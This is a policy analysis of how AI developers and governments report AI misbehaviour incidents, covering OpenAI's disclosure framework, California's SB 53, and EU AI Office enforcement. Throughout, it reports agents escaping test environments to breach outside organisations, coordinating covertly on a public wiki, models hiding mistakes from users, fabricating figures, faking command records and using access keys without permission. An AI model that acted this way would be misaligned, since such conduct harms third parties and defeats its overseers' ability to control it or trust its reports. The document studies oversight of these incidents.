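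OpenAI's first reason shows that a company that discloses only security incidents can leave out thousands of agents coordinating on somebody else's website. The second reason is weaker, because a repeat of known behaviour is useful to an authority. It suggests that the developer's earlier remedies did not work, or did not reach every place where agents run. Less than a week after the agents stopped using the wiki, others reached the internet and began the Hugging Face attack, in which they also left messages for one another. An early report on the wiki might not have prevented that attack, but officials would have learned that agents were getting out of their test environments and cooperating.

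OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* cites another Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had targeted two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May, nearly two months before the main attack. That report was based on two researchers who reviewed the agents' activity.

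### Reviews and late disclosures at other developers

Anthropic also reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three breaches of real organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July. The breaches happened during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. These tests dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

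Anthropic gave the number of runs it had searched, so outsiders can calculate a rate of about one breach for every 47,000 runs. The public can't do this for most AI incidents. The figure is easy to misuse, though, because it averages over all the runs in the review, and a breach can happen only where a model has some route to the outside world. If only a tenth of the runs had such a route, the rate among those would be ten times higher. The figure also includes only the breaches that Anthropic's search could recognise.

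Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

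| Event | Who found it | When the developer knew | When a government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in a retrospective review | By 12 August | Email arrived 10 September; staff saw it 11 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents use the German wiki, 11 May to 2 July | Four outside researchers; OpenAI already knew | Weeks before September; exact date unknown | Unknown | 4 September |
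| Anthropic models breach three organisations, in tests dating back to April | Anthropic, in a retrospective review | By 30 July; exact date unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Gemini hacks three companies, date unknown | Unknown | Nearly two months before publication; exact date unknown | Unknown | After a newspaper's questions; exact date unknown |

OpenAI appears in more of these cases than its competitors. Its agents may well have misbehaved more often, but the company has also run an unusually large search, and researchers and journalists have watched it closely since July.

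### OpenAI's disclosure framework

After the wiki became public, OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company uses "misalignment" broadly, for behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development to public use. Hürriyet Daily News notes that an incident need not have caused harm or belong to a wider pattern to be covered. The framework could therefore reveal near misses, which most legal definitions exclude, and it addresses both of OpenAI's reasons for keeping quiet about the wiki.

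Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case of unexpected model behaviour. The safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify third parties, go on a slower track with no fixed timetable.

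OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track. The Medicare breach presumably would have too, because it affected another organisation. So the targets cover the cases where telling a government late would matter least. They also apply to publication, whereas a government needs to know when it will be notified. In Canberra, an employee of the responsible minister read about the targets two days after OpenAI announced them and asked Services Australia whether the Medicare breach fell under either one. OpenAI says it is working separately on ways to report incidents to the US government.

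The company released six reports with the framework. The dates of discovery below come from Financial Express.

| What the models did | Discovered (2026) | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work | 9 August | 38 |
| Models in training for the GPT-5.6 series wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes from users | 9 July | 69 |
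| A model used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the financial figures it wanted, and invented them | 25 May | 114 |
| An unreleased model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source | 25 May | 114 |
| Models exchanged messages between separate training samples through an internal software repository | 25 May | 114 |
| Agents shared files on public websites although their task allowed only local files | 16 April | 153 |

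OpenAI took longer to disclose all six incidents than the new targets would allow. Some of the behaviour also happened earlier than the discovery dates suggest. The Indian Express dates what appears to be the same file upload to October 2025, which would mean OpenAI took about seven months to discover it and almost four more to publish it. The company admitted in the framework that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports, and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report.

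The reports give outsiders good evidence that these kinds of behaviour occur, and other developers can check whether their own models do the same. But as OpenAI warned, the reports can't show how often this behaviour occurs. The 27 altered summaries with unwanted instructions would be one in a hundred if the model had written 2,700 summaries in all, but one in a million if it had written 27 million. A regulator might delay a release at the first rate and accept the risk at the second.

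Knowing the total would help, but OpenAI still chose which cases to publish. It said the six were an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents the framework covers. To estimate a rate, an authority would need to know how many runs OpenAI searched, how it searched them, and how many cases it found but decided not to publish.

### Immediate notice or investigation first

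The Australian breach worried other governments. On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's Coordinating Minister for National Security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. Two days later Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert those affected in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. He did not commit to a timeline, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

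Lehane also said that some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear from the company, while others want to know at once. There are sensible reasons to investigate first. Early accounts are often wrong, as Hugging Face's first guesses about its attacker were. A vague warning also takes up the recipient's time, and Services Australia had analysts working overnight to check even a fairly specific notice. A developer that reported every suspicious line in 50 petabytes of records would bury the serious cases, and the Frontier Model Forum objects to broad reporting duties for this reason.

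These reasons only weakly justify the delay in Australia. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. To take a faulty website offline, Services Australia needed to know which website it was and roughly how the agent had got in, but it didn't need an explanation of the agent's behaviour. The agency also had to investigate for itself. After the notice arrived, it went through its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI said. OpenAI could not have done that work for it, and delay can make the work harder because organisations eventually delete their logs.

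A developer can avoid much of the conflict by sending a short notice first and correcting it later. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had adopted this approach, notifying the parties concerned immediately and then updating them regularly. The risk of a false alarm then depends mostly on wording, because the company can state in the notice how sure it is and what it has yet to find out.

The Australian government showed less urgency about telling the public. On 18 September the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Early publicity can help attackers if a flaw is still open, but by then the portal had been offline for three days. OpenAI now lets affected organisations decide whether it names them. This protects victims, but it also lets an agency avoid embarrassment by staying unnamed.

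A requirement to report "immediately" has to take effect at some moment. OpenAI's promise to Singapore takes effect when the company is confident, so OpenAI decides when that is. A fixed legal deadline would be firmer, but it wouldn't guarantee speed either. Services Australia must report data breaches to the country's privacy regulator, but federal auditors found that it had reported 117 of 165 breaches 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The auditors could calculate these delays because they had the dates on which the agency learned of each breach and reported it, whereas the August date for the Medicare breach comes from OpenAI's own account.

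## California's frontier AI law and the state laws modelled on it

California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

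California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the largest developers and a way to shut their models down. He then convened a working group to design a new framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 (2025). The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that companies design their own safety practices under this approach because they hold most of the expertise. They disclose the evidence for those practices, and public bodies check their claims.

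SB 53 focuses more on disclosure than on checking. The working group had concluded that the industry needs independent outside evaluation, but the law only requires large developers to describe the extent to which they use outside evaluators.

### What the state receives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company counts as a "large" developer, and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

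| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
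| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Notice of a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Whistleblower disclosure | Employees who work on these risks, if they choose | The Attorney General, a federal authority or managers | Any time |

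A large developer must follow its own published framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Since the company writes the framework, it can reduce the risk of a penalty by promising little. It may also remove trade secrets and security details from the published text. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law doesn't give officials a routine right to read it.

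The summaries on internal use are the state's only regular source of information about unreleased models. They cover whatever assessments the company has made, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty of this kind gives companies a reason to assess less rigorously, or not at all. A summary also depends on what its writers know, and even OpenAI's incident leaders did not have all the facts in July.

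To help such warnings reach a company's leaders, SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for employees who work on severe risks. Developers must normally share what comes through it with officers and directors every quarter. The law also protects these employees if they go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. But the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who had only seen agents leaving notes for one another might not have met that test.

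### Four kinds of incident

The law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
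4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under this law, a developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft of its most powerful model unless somebody gets hurt. The 24-hour rule, too, applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If a model escaped its developer's control and was about to disable a hospital's equipment, the developer would have no duty under this rule until someone was injured, unless the model had also used deception of the kind described in the fourth category.

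Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI had to report it only if it fell under the deception category. Arnold and Llerena examined each part of that category's definition in July 2026, before the detailed reports came out.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the company's test with stolen information. But the agents may just have used every means available, and nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked command records that outside investigators found in August slightly strengthen the case for deception, but an agent can escape through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. The definition also requires that the deception serve to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring.

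The exception for evaluations probably did not apply because, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena considered the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The breach was an unsupervised cyberattack by agents that had escaped their test environment, so it resembled the conduct in the definition but did not cause harm on that scale. They point out that most improvements in capability increase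 the potential consequences of what a model does, so greater capability alone can hardly be enough to meet the requirement.

On the other hand, many agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. This suggests that OpenAI had less control over its models than it believed, which could reasonably count as a material increase in risk. But the developer is the first to judge whether it does, and it has an interest in concluding that it need not report.

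When Newsom signed SB 53, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous AI systems as examples of what companies would have to report. Many readers would therefore have expected the law to cover the breach. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, says it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify European Union authorities about the breach under a different set of rules.

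Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition requires conclusions before anyone has the evidence. A developer has to decide whether a model was deceptive and whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but officials want reports partly so that they can answer those questions. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. The outside investigators, who produced much of the evidence about the agents' intentions, did not make their last visit until 16 August.

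The law also leaves unclear when the deadline starts. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an article for company lawyers, points out that the law never defines "discover" and advises companies to decide for themselves what it means. One company might count from the day its staff noticed an intrusion, and another from the day its lawyers concluded that the event qualified, which could be weeks later.

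### The case for a narrow definition

Business groups already thought SB 53 went too far before it passed. The Los Angeles Times quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complaining that companies would spend time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". A wider definition would require them to spend more time and money.

The report itself takes little work to write, though, since it needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and a statement of whether internal use was involved. Most of the work is probably in deciding whether a report is due, and a complicated definition makes that harder. Arnold and Llerena suggest using a broad definition where the report is brief and keeping narrow ones for more demanding disclosures.

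Overload is a more serious concern, because the Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer. The number of reports would depend heavily on what counts as one incident. A small team could probably have read a separate report on each of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified. But requiring a report for each agent on the German wiki would have produced thousands of reports from that episode alone. A broad definition of an incident would need a rule that lets a developer report related events together.

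Arnold and Llerena also propose different timetables. A developer could send a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would interfere with containing an incident. It could cover many less urgent events in periodic reports. This would meet part of the objection about cost, since engineers would not have to write a full report while they were still stopping an attack.

Confidentiality also matters to companies, which may write less candidly if competitors or litigants can read their reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. The exemption weakens the case for a narrow definition, because developers can report more without publishing more. But it also prevents outsiders from pointing out what a report omitted. The researchers who reconstructed the German wiki episode, for example, could not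 have checked a confidential report against their findings.

### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 does not create a register of frontier developers. Each company determines for itself whether it has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and outsiders usually can't measure this. Once a model goes on sale, officials know that it exists and can ask how the company trained it. But if a company only uses the model internally, officials have to find out about it before they can show that the law applies, and only companies that accept that the law covers them file the reports that would disclose it.

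California's law doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General to inspect a company or demand its training records. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report, and could obtain documents in the lawsuit, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, concludes that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

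The state might learn little about a hypothetical startup that has raised $2 billion from investors but earns only $40 million a year. Suppose the startup trains a model above the threshold and uses it only for its own research. Because its revenue is low, it does not have to publish a framework or send summaries on internal use. It does not need a transparency report either, because it has not released the model, and lending the model to an outside tester for evaluation does not count as release. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but it would not face the law's civil penalties for failing to, because those apply only to large developers.

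This gap may be small for now, because the leading companies are well known and have revenues far above the threshold. But the state still does not know what to ask those companies about. For example, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research prototype. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state that this prototype existed, unless the company had assessed the catastrophic risk of using it internally and included that assessment in a summary.

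Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to focus more on unreleased models, because developers will probably be the first to use their most capable systems and may remove safeguards to test them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel advising Newsom recommended in November that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This would give the state regular information about internal use, even when a company has done no assessments and had no incidents, though the state would still need some way to check the figures.

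The threshold also excludes smaller models, some of which can be dangerous. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) uses this example to argue for incident reporting that doesn't depend on the frontier developers. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

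### How the law provides for its own correction

Legislators could learn from two reviews that SB 53 needs changing. Each year from 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature an anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. By the same date, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update some of the law's definitions. The Attorney General will also produce a yearly summary of whistleblower reports.

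The incident summary covers only critical safety incidents, so the Hugging Face breach probably won't appear in it, and the year's other well-known breaches may be missing for the same reason. A legislator who relied on the first summary could conclude that 2026 had few incidents. The office could correct this impression by also describing events below the threshold, but the law doesn't require developers to report those.

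The Department of Technology's review doesn't fill the gap either. When Newsom signed the law, his office announced that the department would recommend "appropriate updates to the law" every year (Governor of California, 2025). But the statute lists only three definitions for review, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. The department has no duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face breach.

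It does have to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, so it could take up the lack of a register.

The Office of Emergency Services can't widen the incident definition by regulation. SB 53 lets it make rules on incident reporting only to accept a federal rule or guidance document as a substitute, which must be at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then meet California's reporting duty by following the federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require reports to go to California. This could soon matter, because the White House told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). If California accepted such a process and federal officials didn't share the reports, the state would lose one of its few sources of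 information. Congress could also override the state law altogether.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later policy. They advise California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They also include triage (sorting incident information by urgency) among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. Several contributors to the study have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the result. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was an adviser, at OpenAI.

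The Hugging Face case shows why the order of review matters. SB 53 requires the office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review reports from the public, so an overworked team would naturally start with the developers. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had written to the office that week, its report would have been the only early warning, and officials would have had no duty to review it. A better rule might give priority to any report of an ongoing attack or an unidentified attacker, whoever sends it.

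Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers public bodies to verify what companies claim, while ARI sees no systematic way to verify compliance. The statute supports ARI's reading better. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would need evidence from another source to show that a statement was false.

### New York and Illinois

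New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and Illinois adds an audit requirement. Arnold and Llerena write that all three states define the term identically, so their doubts about whether the Hugging Face breach meets the definition apply in each state. If the breach falls outside the definition, no state's reporting deadline applies to it, however short.

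A shared definition saves companies from applying three different tests to the same event, but it also prevents the states from learning from one another. If New York had used a broader definition, California could have seen how many more reports arrived and whether they were useful. If one state misses an incident, the others probably will too. If California alone changed its definition, it would create the first real comparison, but developers would have more legal work.

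The laws also limit what a state may do with the information it receives. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets and security. This permission does not mention summaries on internal use, and the office must limit access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

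Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because national security officials are most likely to need information about unreleased models. A state agency may lack both the expertise to interpret a summary and the authority to act on it. Their example is a report that sits in an Illinois agency and never reaches the federal government. Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a summary may describe weaknesses in a model that nobody outside the company has seen. A state could protect that interest by sharing summaries with named federal offices under confidentiality rules.

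California's list of permitted recipients also leaves out foreign governments and the victims of an attack. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach to California, the law would not have given the state a direct way to warn Australia. The office could have told the federal government, which might then have passed the warning on.

### Changes proposed since August

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would limit potential serious incidents to conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

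That would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare breach, in which an agent retrieved non-public files. It would leave out some other behaviour that officials might want to know about. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test could not load a practice copy of a US government form, so it found the real one on a State Department website. Hoefer reports that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department said that its systems had not been compromised, so OpenAI's wording would not apply, even though the model had repeatedly taken real actions that nobody intended.

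GovAI recommends a broader reporting duty that would include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on which data developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done so. SB 53 has no such step, and a developer "may" amend a report it has filed but doesn't have to.

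On 18 September Newsom ordered two state agencies to propose changes. He asked how the state could add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to what companies must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, published in mid-November, recommends broader incident reporting, with a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, licensing independent auditors, and letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each shutdown order and update its safety guidance.

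The shorter deadline would matter less than the broader definition. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it, so a 48-hour rule would have gained the government little time. In the Medicare case, the rule could have given California a report about four weeks before OpenAI told Australia, but only if the law covered the breach. Shortening the deadline without changing the definition would worsen the problem Arnold and Llerena identify, because developers would have only two days to decide whether an event showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

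California went from the breach to detailed recommendations in about four months, which is fast for a government. But Newsom acted after companies voluntarily disclosed incidents and the press covered them, and SB 53's reporting system did not prompt the work. Lawsuits may also produce information, since they can force companies to hand over documents. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

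The proposals had not become law by early December. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and wants it passed before he leaves office. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to pursue full incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom also plans an executive order to help agencies prepare for the new rules before they pass. The order may save time later, but only the legislature can change the definition of a critical safety incident.

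## The European Union's AI Office

Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that, according to Commission officials on 31 July, both companies told the European Commission, the EU's executive body, about their agents' break-ins before they told the public. OpenAI had discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced it the next day, so the Commission can't have known long before the public did. But OpenAI did tell the Commission directly about an event that California's law probably didn't require anyone to report.

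The Commission supervises the most capable models through its AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow those rules since 2 August 2025, but the Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, two days after the officials spoke. In July it still had to accept whatever the companies offered. It can now demand technical documentation, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* explains.

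### How the Office can learn about a model

The AI Office's first information about a model usually comes from the developer's notification. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training ends. California has no equivalent requirement. But the European duty applies only to "providers", which the Act defines in terms of putting a model on the market. A company could therefore argue that it need not report a research prototype it never plans to sell.

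Article 53 also requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, but they hand it to the Office only on request. In 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter also agree to send the Office their safety frameworks, without the redactions in the public versions, and a report on each new high-risk model around the time it goes on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

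Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act doesn't give a number of days for these reports, but the Code does.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
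| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. While the incident remains unresolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

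The five-day deadline for reporting the Hugging Face breach would have fallen on 25 July. A first report sent that day could have included little about why the agents attacked, but the next one would have been due by 22 August, after the outside investigators' last visit. California doesn't require such updates.

These deadlines would not have helped in the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach, but the Code's signatories also agree to look for incidents in outside sources, such as press reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report incidents to them.

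The cybersecurity row matters because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers the harms in the other three rows but does not mention cyberattacks as such. A developer that has not signed the Code (Meta refused to in 2025) could therefore argue that the Hugging Face breach was not a serious incident, because nobody died and no power station stopped working. The Commission could answer that the breach caused serious harm to property, but it would have to win that argument before it could complain about a late report.

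Even for signatories, someone has to decide whether a breach is "serious". None of the four rows clearly describes what OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki, and OpenAI maintained that it wasn't a security incident. The company nevertheless sent the Commission an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. The Office may therefore have known about the wiki before the researchers published their findings on 4 September, or it may have learned about it afterwards from news reports.

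When reports leave gaps, the Office can request information from the company under Article 91. The request must name its legal basis and purpose, specify what the company has to provide, and set a deadline. A company that ignores it, or answers with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before sending a request, the Office can hold a less formal "structured dialogue" with the company to discuss what information the Office needs.

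Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself when the company's answers are insufficient or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat. It can request the source code or access to the model through a programming interface, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests. If the results raise serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.

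This would be more useful for finding out what a model can do than who at a company ignored a warning. The Act gives the Office powers to enter premises and interview people, but a legal note published by Mondaq describes those powers in connection with AI systems, the finished products in which companies use their models, rather than the models themselves.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and the Commission hasn't recognised it. The panel must give the facts and its reasons. The Office doesn't have to act on an alert, but can use it as grounds for evaluating a model even if the developer has reported nothing.

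Engineers, contractors and others who work with a developer can contact the Office through a whistleblower tool. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that they can write anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Follow-up questions help when an informant has seen only part of a problem. Anonymity may matter more here than legal protection because many employees of the largest developers work in California, whose frontier AI law does not list the European Commission among the recipients of protected disclosures.

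Outsiders have fewer options. Companies that build products on a developer's model can file a formal complaint that the developer has broken its obligations. The public has a separate complaints tool, but it does not cover those obligations. The operator of the German wiki could write to the Commission, but it could file a formal complaint that OpenAI had failed to report what happened on the wiki only if it also built products on OpenAI's models.

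### From briefings to formal questions

In July an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally on the companies' briefings. The Office sent its first requests for information about four weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq's legal note dates them to 29 August, a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said only that they went out in August.

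One set of requests concerned copyright. It went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. The missing summaries were easy to detect because anyone can check whether a company has published one. The other set concerned safety, and asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. On these subjects the Office has to rely much more on the companies' answers. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

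The date of the Office's first formal request about the agents' attacks is harder to establish. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' 14 October report *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says that the requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three breaches, and that the Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that Virkkunen, in a speech on 14 October, described the requests in more general terms and did not name the companies. The security questions included whether developers ran models in environments that the models could not break out of.

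Virkkunen gave four Portuguese journalists a clearer timeline in Lisbon on 9 November. She said the August requests had asked the leading companies about their general practices, and all of them had answered. She said the Office had then sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents "last Friday", which Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* identifies as 6 November. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* date the Commission's questions about the incidents to October. Both dates could be right if informal contact came first. But 6 November is probably the better date for the formal questions, because Virkkunen was speaking on the record about something her own staff had done three days earlier.

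| Date (2026) | What the Commission did or received |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic brief it before publishing |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| Late August | The Office sends its first requests, on general safety practices and on copyright |
| Date unknown | OpenAI sends an incident report on the German wiki |
| 9 October | Virkkunen discusses the incidents with the scientific panel |
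| October or 6 November | The Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents |
| 24 November | It receives the companies' replies |
| Early December | It is still assessing them |

*L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, gives the date of the replies and reports that each company had received two requests. If the November date for the second request is right, the Office took 96 days from the start of its powers to ask about the incidents, and the companies took 18 days to reply. The 96 days are long compared with the Code's five-day deadline for a developer's first report, though the Office had other work in its first months and OpenAI's technical report did not appear until 26 August.

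The Commission had opened no formal proceeding by early December, although some news outlets called the requests an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A proceeding could lead to a fine. It could also worsen relations with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

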